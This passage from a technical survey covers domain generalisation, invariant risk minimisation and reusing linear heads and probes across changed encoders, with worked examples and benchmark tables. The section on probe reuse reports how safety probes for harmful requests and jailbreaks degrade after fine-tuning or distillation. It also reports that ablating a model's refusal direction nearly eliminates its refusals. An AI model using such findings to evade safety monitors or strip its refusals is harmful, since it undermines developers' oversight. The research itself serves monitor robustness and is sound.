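| 0.72s + 0.69e, Liu's optimum | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The optimum is almost unpredictable, but it has the lowest error because it barely varies. It also gives slightly more weight to s than to e, although Liu's theorem states that the optimal encoder in such an example gives more weight to e. The example still proves that optimizing the objective need not select s alone.

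Liu then trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of this system, with five runs each. "Causal fidelity" is the share of an encoder's sensitivity that goes to s. Its mean was 0.49, close to equal sensitivity, so it does not show that the encoders tracked e instead of s. The neural encoders' error was 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's. However, Liu states no limit on the size of the neural encoders' output, and multiplying the linear encoder's output by 0.084 would reduce its error by the same percentage.

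Liu reports that with 10 to 100 background variables, the best linear encoder ignores s almost completely on average across 12 settings. The settings as described in the supplement can't produce that result. In one of them, the coupling is 0.1 and the noise in s has variance 0.01, so s has a variance of about 0.015. An encoder that outputs s has an error no larger than that, while any unit-length encoder that ignores s has an error of at least 0.10, the noise variance of the background variables.

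The last experiment used small recurrent networks on a nonlinear oscillator. Networks trained to predict both variables had internal states more correlated with e than with s in 55% of runs, against 24% for networks trained to predict s alone. The differences between the two correlations were tiny, and when Liu required the correlation with e to be 5% larger, the counts fell to 1 of 51 and 0 of 49. After a shift that doubled the noise in e, among other changes, median error rose by a factor of 1.82 for the networks trained on both variables and did not rise for those trained on s alone. But only the networks trained on both had to predict e, and doubling the noise in e would raise even a perfect predictor's total error by a factor of about 1.9.

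The remaining, narrower point is that low prediction error does not determine which variables an encoder represents. This agrees with a standard result, restated in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025), that different causal structures can produce the same observational data but respond differently to interventions. Liu's experiments don't support the extension to language models and other large systems.

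### Identifying latent variables before selecting causes

IRM trains the encoder and looks for a shared head at the same time. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, separate the steps in a method called iCaRL, which allows both the encoder and the predictor to be nonlinear:

1. Learn the latent variables with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses the input and reconstructs it. This version also uses the label and the environment during training.
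2. Test every pair of latent variables for dependence, with and without conditioning on the label, and select pairs that become more dependent as its causes.
3. Fit one predictor to the selected causes by ordinary training on all environments.

The second step relies on the fact that independent causes can become dependent once their shared effect is known. If Y = Z1 + Z2 and the two causes are independent, knowing Z1 doesn't help predict Z2. But if Y is known to be 10, a Z1 of 7 implies a Z2 of 3. The third step needs no penalty for head disagreement, because the average label given its causes is assumed to be the same in every environment. For a new input, an optimisation procedure infers the latent variables without the label.

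Lu and colleagues prove that the first step of their method identifies the latent variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each variable. The proof assumes that the density of the latent variables, given the label and environment, belongs to a broad exponential family and changes in enough independent ways across combinations of label and environment. They conclude that the final predictor has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk if data is unlimited and there are no hidden common causes.

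The paper's selection rule needs at least two causes, and it can fail when those causes are correlated. Suppose Z1 and Z2 are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and Y is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1.5. Z1 and Z2 are then independent given Y, so the test misses both. The paper allows arbitrary causal links between the latent variables, so its assumptions do not exclude this case.

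The required number of environments can also be large. The theorem uses at least two statistics per latent variable, and the number of label-environment combinations must exceed the total number of statistics by one. The Colored MNIST experiment had ten latent variables, so it needed at least 21 combinations, but two labels and two training environments provide only four. The theorem therefore does not explain iCaRL's test accuracy of 68.8%, against 62.8% for IRM in the same comparison.

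Lu and colleagues also tested a version of the running example in which Y equals X1 exactly, so Y has variance 1, and only the noise in X2 changes. When the inputs were X1 and X2 themselves, or linear mixtures of them, ERM and IRM had a test error of 0.00 and iCaRL had about 1.00, no better than always predicting zero. After a nonlinear mixing, the test errors were 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. iCaRL did much better than the other two, but all three did far worse than always predicting zero.

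## A fixed head on a changed encoder

A head can also fail when the encoder changes, even if the distribution of inputs and labels stays the same. A developer may fine-tune the encoder, retrain it from scratch or replace it with a newer one, and leave the old head in place. The head then applies its weights to different features.

### The cost of a linear change

Suppose that wᵀφ was the best linear prediction under squared loss, and that the new encoder outputs φ′ = Aφ for some matrix A. The old head now predicts wᵀAφ, which differs from the old prediction by wᵀ(A − I)φ. Because the product of a best head's error and each feature averages to zero, the mean square of this difference adds to the risk in full:

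added risk = wᵀ(A − I)Σ(A − I)ᵀw.

If A has an inverse, the head A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, times w) restores every old prediction, as the last section showed. The added risk then equals the old head's excess risk, which matches the value from the identity for data shift. If A discards a feature, even the best head may not recover the whole loss.

Encoder changes that look harmless can greatly increase a fixed head's error. Doubling every feature adds wᵀΣw to the error, as much as predicting zero for every input. A retrained network may also learn the same features in a different order, which doesn't affect the accuracy of its own head but can ruin the old head's predictions.

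This problem is easier to repair than data shift. The same correction works in every environment, so if w was a best head in all of them, A⁻ᵀw is too. The repair also needs no labels, because a developer who still has the old encoder can run unlabelled inputs through both encoders and regress the old score wᵀφ on the new features. If the change is exactly linear and the inputs vary in every direction, the regression returns A⁻ᵀw.

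### A rotation

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variance 1, and the head has length 1. If the new encoder rotates the features by an angle θ, the old head's excess risk is 2(1 − cos θ). Multiplying the old score by cos θ, the best single factor, lowers this to sin²θ. The last column assumes Gaussian features and a classifier that uses only the sign of the score.

| Rotation | Excess risk of the old head | After the best rescaling | Decisions reversed |
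|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 90° | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, so the old head does no better than predicting zero at 60° and does worse at 90°.

The angle determines the excess risk only because both features have the same variance. If the head is (1, 0) and the second feature has variance v, the excess risk is (1 − cos θ)² + v sin²θ. At 30° this is 0.02 if v is 0.01, and about 25 if v is 100. A large rotation adds little risk if the direction that the head now picks up barely varies.

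### Why training can fix the head

IRMv1, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, fixes the head at 1 and still learns good predictors, because each training gradient passes through the head and moves the encoder towards features that suit it. The rotation example differs because no training moves the encoder back.

An encoder can adapt in the same way to a K-class classifier with a fixed matrix W, in which each row gives the score of one class. A developer can draw the rows at random or make them perpendicular, and never train them. If the rows are linearly independent, the encoder can produce features that give any K scores, so fixing W rules out no predictions in principle. Training may be harder or easier than with a learned head.

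A *probe* is a small classifier, usually a linear head, trained on a network's internal activations to detect a property such as a harmful request. Fine-tuning normally optimises the network's own output without taking the probe into account, so it does not push the encoder to stay compatible with the probe.

### When separate encoders agree up to a linear map

Two networks with different random starting weights rarely learn the same features. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) give conditions under which the features differ only by an invertible linear map. They consider models that assign label y a probability proportional to exp(w_yᵀφ(x)), including ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

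Suppose that a second model, with features φ′ and label vectors w′_y, gives the same probabilities for every input. For any two labels a and b, the log of the ratio of their probabilities must match:

(w_a − w_b)ᵀφ(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)ᵀφ′(x).

With M features, we choose M pairs of labels and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. This gives Lᵀφ(x) = L′ᵀφ′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then φ′(x) = Aφ(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ, and A is the same for every x.

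The proof needs at least M + 1 labels, where M is the number of features. A yes-or-no classifier provides only one equation, so if it has a hundred features, equal probabilities determine one combination of them and leave the others undetermined. A language model's labels are its possible next tokens. There are tens of thousands of these, usually far more than the model has features.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a version for models with equal scores and add a bound for models that agree only approximately. Their result implies that if two networks have equal scores and share a fixed matrix W with as many independent rows as there are features, the linear map A between their features must be the identity. Keeping such a head while retraining the encoder would therefore preserve the old coordinates, provided the new network reproduced the old scores, but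 developers usually retrain to improve the scores.

Linear identifiability is useful but limited for carrying a head over to another encoder. It makes a linear correction possible, but the uncorrected head can still fail because A can be any invertible matrix. The result also applies only to the last layer, whereas people often fit probes to middle layers. It assumes that the two models give identical probabilities, which real models don't.

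*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models using CKA, a similarity score. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be right, and 0.274 in the later layers. The low later score does not refute the theorem, because the models gave different answers and because CKA ignores rotations and overall rescaling but falls under other invertible linear maps, which a new head could undo. High scores are weak evidence too, since untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones 0.612.

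### Stitching and compatible features

*Model stitching* tests directly whether a simple map connects two networks. The lower layers of one network process the input, a fitted map converts the result, and the upper layers of the other network finish the computation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between small and large models of the same family. Each map was linear apart from a constant shift and was trained to reproduce the other model's activations. The table gives the next-token prediction loss.

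| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small feeding large | Large feeding small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the stitched models beats the small model on its own. The loss is a logarithm, so the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the correct token's probability is typically about 2.5 times lower. The maps preserve a good deal but are far from the exact equivalence in the theorem.

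Probes fared better. Chen and colleagues fitted a probe to the smaller Pythia model, mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller one's space, and applied the probe without retraining. Its average accuracy over eight yes-or-no tasks was similar to that of a probe fitted to the larger model. This is plausible because the map has to preserve only one direction for a probe to work, but many for the upper layers of a network.

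Lee and Kondor used this fact to move probes between model families. They fitted 11 probes to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then used unlabelled text to fit a map from another model's activations to only the directions the probes use. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes, with a randomly initialised model as a control.

| Property | Original model | Qwen, 3B | Mistral, 7B | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
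| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The jailbreaking probe shows that success on several properties does not guarantee success on the next. Lee and Kondor also tested properties outside those covered by the probes used to build the restricted map. On one of these, privacy violations, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on Mistral with a map of the full activations and 0.677 with the restricted map. They see the lower figure as an advantage of the restricted map, because it reveals that the map was not built for that property. Since the probe still worked with the full map, a developer could use the full map for prediction and the restricted one to warn that a property was not covered.

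Features are *backward compatible* if old heads and stored feature vectors still work with a new encoder. An image-search company, for example, can then change encoders without recomputing the features of every stored picture. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) obtain compatibility for language models by building a common 3,072-dimensional space from four models and then freezing it. A developer adds a new model by fitting two linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it, on unlabelled text. The existing adapters and probes stay unchanged.

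One probe for each of nine properties was fitted to the four original models and applied unchanged to a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. The average AUROC was 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on the new one. Most probes carried over almost perfectly, but the one for bias fell from at least 0.956 to 0.853.

Before building the common space, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map could match each candidate model's activations to those of a reference model, and excluded the candidates that failed. The match was correct in at least 90% of cases for the models they kept and at most 5% for the others. The 0.959 therefore applies only to compatible models. Compatible models can still lose information in the common space. Passing OLMo's 4,096-dimensional activations into it and back recovered only 73% of their variance.

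### How fine-tuning moves features unevenly

Fine-tuning starts from the old encoder, so the new features usually stay closer to the old ones than those of a separately trained network. But fine-tuning doesn't necessarily apply the same linear map to every input's features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains why with a two-layer linear network.

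For a linear encoder φ(x) = Bx with head w, a gradient step on the squared loss of one training example (x, y) changes B by a multiple of (wᵀBx − y)wxᵀ. The features of another input u therefore change in proportion to xᵀu, and they don't change if u is perpendicular to every training input. The step also grows with the error, so a poor initial head causes a large change in the features of training inputs but none in those of such a u.

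A small example makes the damage visible. Let the label be x₁ + x₂, and let the pretrained encoder output exactly this sum as its only feature, so the right head is 1. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero. Training can then change the encoder's weight on x₁ but not its weight on x₂. With very small steps, training ends as follows:

| Initial head | Final weight on x₁ | Final head | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
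|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, fitted before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but in the first two, no single head is right for both kinds of input. When the head starts at 0, the best head after fine-tuning is 0.79 for inputs that vary only in x₁ and still 1 for inputs that vary only in x₂. Before fine-tuning, a head of 1 was best for both, so fine-tuning destroyed the pretrained encoder's head agreement.

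The remedy, shown in the last row, is to fit the head to the frozen encoder first and then fine-tune both. This makes the initial error smaller, so the features move less. Kumar and colleagues reported average results over ten datasets in 2022. On familiar data, ordinary fine-tuning was two percentage points more accurate than training the head alone, but on shifted data it was seven points less accurate. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by one point on familiar data and ten on shifted data. The models they tested are old, but the gradient argument does not depend on their age.

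### Probes reused after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a base language model into several successors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after this fine-tuning. He fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by *distillation*. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

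The main test used 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos also measured the angle between the *safety directions* of the base model and the successor. A model's safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The table gives the AUROC for the distilled models.

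| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

On the chat models, the AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, so by this comparison the probes lost almost nothing. A stricter comparison, motivated by excess risk, is with a probe fitted to the new model. Every reused probe has a lower AUROC than the newly fitted one, by 0.006 to 0.033 on the distilled models and by 0.010 to 0.027 on the chat models. The new models represent the difference between safe and unsafe prompts more clearly, and the old probes capture only part of that improvement.

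A 35° rotation does little harm partly because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change it. The harm also depends on how much the features vary along the direction the probe rotates toward. Suppose the classes differ only along one direction, with within-class variance 1 there and v along the direction the probe rotates toward. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the probe keeps a share cos θ/√(cos²θ + v sin²θ) of the distance between the classes. This equals cos θ if v is 1, but at 30° it rises from 87% to 96% if v is 0.25. In Tsatsos's data, the probes kept between 88% and 98% on the distilled models, where cos θ predicted 82% to 86%. He treats this as an exploratory finding because it comes from four model families and the chat models did not show it consistently.

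Distillation also caused similar rotations in directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle alone is therefore a poor test of whether a probe still works.

AUROC does not measure whether a probe's default threshold still works after fine-tuning. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign, the base probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% at their default threshold. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. A developer who keeps the weights may therefore still have to reset the threshold. The probes' results were also weaker on this second set, where their AUROC in separating benign from toxic prompts was 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models, against 0.640 for a classifier that used only the text. Part of what survives fine-tuning may be sensitivity to alarming language.

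Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found similar stability for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They took the probe's direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the chat version. On six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probe.

The direction for refusing requests did not carry over in the same way. When Du and colleagues removed the chat model's own refusal direction from its activations, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model's activations left refusals at 95%. This is compatible with Tsatsos's probe carrying over to the chat version of the same model, because his probe detects whether a request is harmful, which the base model already represents to some extent. Du and colleagues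 changed whether the model refuses, and fine-tuning may have built much of the mechanism for refusal.

Reuse is even harder when the label depends on the model. Usama and Chang fitted probes that predict whether a model will answer a reasoning problem correctly, and tested each probe on the other models. The average accuracy was 66%, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The labels change along with the encoder, because one model may solve a problem that another gets wrong, so even a perfect map between their features would not make the old head correct.

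## Experiments on keeping, refitting and adapting the head

A developer who moves a model to a new environment can keep the head, refit it, or adapt it. Keeping the head requires no data from the new environment, refitting it requires labels, and adapting it often requires only unlabelled inputs. A comparison of these methods therefore means little unless the reader knows what data each one used.

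### One head on realistic data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, to compare ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and several methods that match feature distributions. For each dataset, they held out one environment for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices.

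They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and they tested three rules:

- *Training-environment validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on spare examples pooled from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-environment-out* trains with each training environment removed in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the removed ones.
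- *Test-environment validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment.

The first two rules use neither inputs nor labels from the test environment. The last rule uses labels from it, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

The rule for selecting hyperparameters can determine which method performs best. In Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour is about 85% accurate on the pooled validation examples, while one that uses only shape can reach 75%. Validating on the training environments therefore favours hyperparameters that let the model rely on colour. Leave-one-environment-out validation does too, because colour is at least 80% accurate in whichever environment is removed. Validation favours shape only when it uses labels from the test environment, where colour usually predicts the wrong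 label.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented ERM had state-of-the-art accuracy across the datasets. On PACS, for example, it averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published result. Some of that gain may come from their use of ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18 used in most earlier work on PACS.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued that artificial shifts such as coloured digits do not generally reflect the shifts that arise in practice. They assembled ten datasets with the help of experts in each field, including photographs from 323 camera traps, tissue slides from five hospitals and molecules grouped by their core structure. Models train on labelled examples from known environments. At test time they receive inputs without labels, sometimes with the name of the environment. A software package supplies the data splits and the default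 networks and hyperparameters.

Standard training did substantially worse out of distribution on every WILDS dataset, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. In one satellite-image task, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. We can't infer from WILDS how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets that had them. They left out several candidates, including driving scenes from different locations, where the shift caused no appreciable drop.

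### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 scores are dated, but newer comparisons have not produced a general winner either. Yoshida and Slavakis compared ERM with IRMv1 and two later approximations of IRM, Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM. No method trained on inputs or labels from the test environment. They used Colored MNIST, PACS, a set of coloured clothing pictures, and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

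| Test accuracy | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured clothing | 28.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 51.2% |

IRMv1 averaged 68.2% over all four datasets and ERM averaged 48.4%. The whole difference comes from the coloured datasets, since on PACS and VLCS alone IRMv1 averaged 67.0% and ERM 67.2%.

ERM had scored nine points higher on PACS and almost 20 points higher on VLCS in DomainBed than it did here. The two studies used different networks and protocols, and those differences evidently mattered more than the choice between ERM and IRMv1.

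Bai and colleagues found a similar split when they trained only heads on frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions. IRMv1 beat ERM by 43 percentage points on coloured digits but did worse by five points on a version of Waterbirds. Neither method used test data for training.

The hospital study by Zhang and Li also kept the test hospital out of training. A linear classifier identified the hospital 72.1% of the time from ordinary supervised features and 39.7% from the features of their full method. The full method did not reduce AUROC on the training hospitals (0.867 against 0.865). But its encoder was trained specifically to hide the hospital, and the earlier examples with reversed labels show that hiding the environment doesn't make the best head the same in every environment.

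The benchmarks may favour ERM. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that many benchmark shifts leave intact the unreliable correlations that ERM exploits. If so, a tie with ERM on such a benchmark is little evidence of how the methods would compare under a shift that breaks those correlations.

### Is the encoder or the head at fault?

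When a model fails in a new environment, its loss has two parts. Let R* be the lowest risk that a linear head could reach if the encoder had kept every useful feature. Then

R_e(w) − R* = [R_e(w) − R_e(w_e)] + [R_e(w_e) − R*].

The first bracket is the excess risk of the old head, which refitting removes. The second is the added risk from missing features, which no linear head can remove. In environment A of the running example, the two parts are easy to separate after τ² rises from 1 to 100.

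| Features kept | Risk of the old head | Risk after refitting | Best risk with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 82.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| X2 alone | 90.7 | 16.7 | 9.1 |

With X2 alone, the old head accounts for 74.1 of the loss and the missing feature for only 7.6.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that real networks are in a similar position. From a simple experiment, they conclude that ERM may already learn sufficient features and that the bottleneck is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. They add that retraining only the last layer on a small amount of target data should work very well. Such a refit uses target labels, so its success would show what the features contain but not how well a developer could do without those labels.

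Whether a given number of labels is small depends on the number of features. With 512 Gaussian features and a correct linear model, unregularised least squares on 1,000 examples has an expected excess risk of 1.05 times the noise variance. With 10,000 examples, this falls to 0.05 times. A developer with a few hundred labels needs regularisation, or features in which only a few directions matter.

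### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Refitting doesn't always require labels from the new environment. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed refitting on balanced groups in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A developer trains the whole network by ERM, freezes the encoder, and fits a new head to labelled examples in which each combination of label and background is equally common. Balancing the groups requires recording each example's background as well as its label.

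An idealised bird classifier illustrates the effect of the balanced data. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The body feature equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The background feature is also 1 or −1 and equals y in 95% of the training examples. The two features are independent given the label, and the loss is logistic.

| Data for fitting the head | Weight on body | Weight on background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
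|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2.94 | 99.3% | 31.8% |
| Balanced | 2 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing removes only the weight on the background, because the background no longer predicts the label. The weight on the body was already correct. On data like the original training set, balancing lowers accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%, so it is harmful if the distribution doesn't shift.

As with tests of agreement between heads, the balanced examples should preferably be ones the encoder has not trained on.

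Bai and colleagues more recently tested how much the head alone affects accuracy. On their version of Waterbirds with frozen CLIP features, ERM reached 52.7% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and group DRO reached 79.8%. Group DRO used the group labels in training, and all methods used them in validation, but none trained on test labels or test inputs. Since both methods used the same encoder, the 27-point difference comes entirely from the head. However, CLIP learned its features from a huge range of captioned pictures, so the result does not show that ERM on a single narrow dataset would learn features as good.

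### Adjusting the features of each environment

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a different way to use existing features, *domain-adjusted regression* (DARE). DARE adjusts each environment's features separately to bring them into a common space, then learns a linear predictor there, instead of learning one function of the raw features. The training objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. They prove that the predictor is robust under their own model of shift, and report that it consistently matched or beat earlier methods on fine-tuned features.

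Centring and scaling the features can give different environments the same best head. Suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and code the label y as 1 or −1. The first hospital's scanner outputs y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the second's outputs 10 plus three times such a value. Under logistic loss, the best slope is 2 at the first hospital and ⅔ at the second, and the intercepts also differ. If each hospital subtracts its mean reading and divides by its standard deviation, the best slope is 2.83 and the best intercept is zero at both. Adjusting a new hospital's readings this way requires only unlabelled inputs.

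The same adjustment does harm when prevalence changes. Suppose 90% of patients at the second hospital are ill. The mean reading rises with the number of ill patients, so centring also subtracts part of the signal. The shared head is then only 62% accurate there, compared with 93% for the best head and 90% for calling every patient ill. The developer can't tell from the inputs alone whether the scanner or the patients changed without further assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

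### Features that ordinary training never learns

Refitting and adjusting the head both fail if the encoder lacks the necessary features. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested this by training several networks that differed only in their random seeds and joining their features into one longer vector. The individual networks performed about equally well. In a number of scenarios with new distributions, the joined features did substantially better than a single network of the same total size.

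So the networks had learned different features, even though one network's features were almost enough for the training task. Suppose, for example, that horns and hooves both identify a cow perfectly in training. A network that has learned to detect horns has almost no training loss left, so further training does little to make it learn hooves. If the new environment contains hornless cows, no head on that network's features can recover the lost accuracy. If a second network happens to have learned hooves, a head on both networks' features can use hooves instead. Making that switch requires labels from the new environment or another reason to trust hooves, because the training data do not favour either feature.

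Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the features may already be sufficient, and Zhang and Bottou show that a richer set does better in some scenarios. These positions are compatible, and a developer can find out which applies by refitting the head on labelled target data. If the refitted head still does badly with plenty of labels, the encoder either lacks information the task needs or stores it in a form that a linear head can't use.

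### Removing directions with invariant pairs

Instead of labels from the new environment, a developer may know which differences between inputs should not matter. Bai and colleagues express this knowledge as *invariant pairs*, such as the same bird on land and on water. Their method, GRIT, works on frozen features:

1. For each pair, subtract one feature vector from the other to get a difference δ.
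2. Average the matrices δδᵀ over the pairs, and find the r directions in which the differences are largest.
3. Project those directions out of every feature vector.
4. Fit the head to what remains, by ERM or another method.

The pairs need no class labels. The procedure uses no inputs or labels from the target environment, but it needs validation data to choose r.

An alternative is a *consistency penalty*, which adds λ times the average of (wᵀδ)² to the training loss. It discourages the head from giving different scores to the two members of a pair, even when the difference comes from noise. For the bird features, now with squared loss and unlimited pairs, suppose the differences have variance 1 along the background, plus noise of variance 0.1 in both directions.

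| Method | Weight on body | Weight on background | Background weight ÷ body weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.16 | 0.76 | 4.7 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| GRIT, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

How a bird is classified depends on the ratio of the weights. The penalty cannot reduce this ratio below about 0.08, because increasing λ also shrinks the useful weight. GRIT uses the pairs only to find the direction, so noise that is equal in all directions does no harm when there are enough pairs.

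With a finite number of pairs, noise tilts the estimated direction. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on this part of the error. For a fixed number of features, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The bound also depends on the weakest unstable direction. For example, even a thousand pairs that change only the background provide no information about an unreliable object in the foreground.

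The theory assumes that the stable features form a linear subspace, that p(y|φ) for those features is the same in every environment, and that the noise is independent and of equal size in every direction. The distribution of the stable features may still change, which can change the best linear head if their relation to the label is nonlinear. Choosing r too small leaves unstable directions in place, and choosing it too large can discard useful ones.

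The experiments used 256 pairs of digits in both colours and 240 pairs of birds on both backgrounds. Bai and colleagues combined each of eight training methods with GRIT and with the consistency penalty. The table lists four of these methods, with test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for the birds.

| Training method | Digits: alone | With penalty | With GRIT | Birds: alone | With penalty | With GRIT |
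|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 48.3% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| RDM | 40.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 52.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% |

GRIT had the higher mean in 15 of the 16 comparisons with the penalty. The exception was on the birds with RDM, which matches the distributions of losses between environments. Some of GRIT's advantages are small, and for group DRO on the birds the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The 16 comparisons are also far from independent, because they share two datasets and one encoder. The more important finding is that the pairs help a lot in either form, since they directly identify what the method should ignore.

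Validation used group labels for the birds and held-out colour environments for the digits. A developer without such data might choose r less well.

Bai and colleagues also tested pairs that cover only part of the problem, using UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. They reversed each correlation separately and also measured accuracy in the worst group.

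| Pairs given to GRIT | Background reversed | Object reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 that change the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each kind | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 that change the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

When the pairs change only the background, accuracy falls below ERM's if the object's correlation reverses, probably because the head has replaced one unreliable feature, the background, with another, the object.

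### Choosing inputs by environment

GRIT still applies one head everywhere. Zuo and Wang argue that no fixed choice of inputs is best when some causes of the label are unobserved. In their example C1 and C2 both cause Y, but the developer can't observe C1:

- Y = C1 + C2 + noise
- X = C1 − C2 + noise

All the variances on the right are 1. X does not cause Y, but it gives information about C1. Using C2 alone gives a risk of 2, and adding X lowers this to 1.5. If X then gains extra noise of variance v and the head stays fixed, the risk becomes 1.5 + v/4, so the head with X does better than C2 alone only while v is below 2.

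EACS learns when to use such inputs. It fits one predictor for each subset of the inputs, using labelled data pooled from all training environments. It then summarises each environment's inputs, for example by their variances and correlations, and learns to predict the best subset from this summary. In a new environment, it computes the summary from unlabelled inputs and selects the matching predictor. It needs no labels from the new environment, but it does need training environments in which X sometimes becomes unreliable.

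EACS keeps each predictor's coefficients fixed. A *contextual predictor* is more flexible because it lets every coefficient vary with the summary. Like EACS, it uses target inputs but no target labels. Zuo and Wang compared the two with methods that use nothing from the target. One dataset had 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as inputs. The other had census records from 50 states and Puerto Rico, with 590 input columns and the logarithm of income as the label.

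| Mean squared error | Target data used | Bicycles | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | None | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | None | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | None | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | Unlabelled inputs | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | Unlabelled inputs | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

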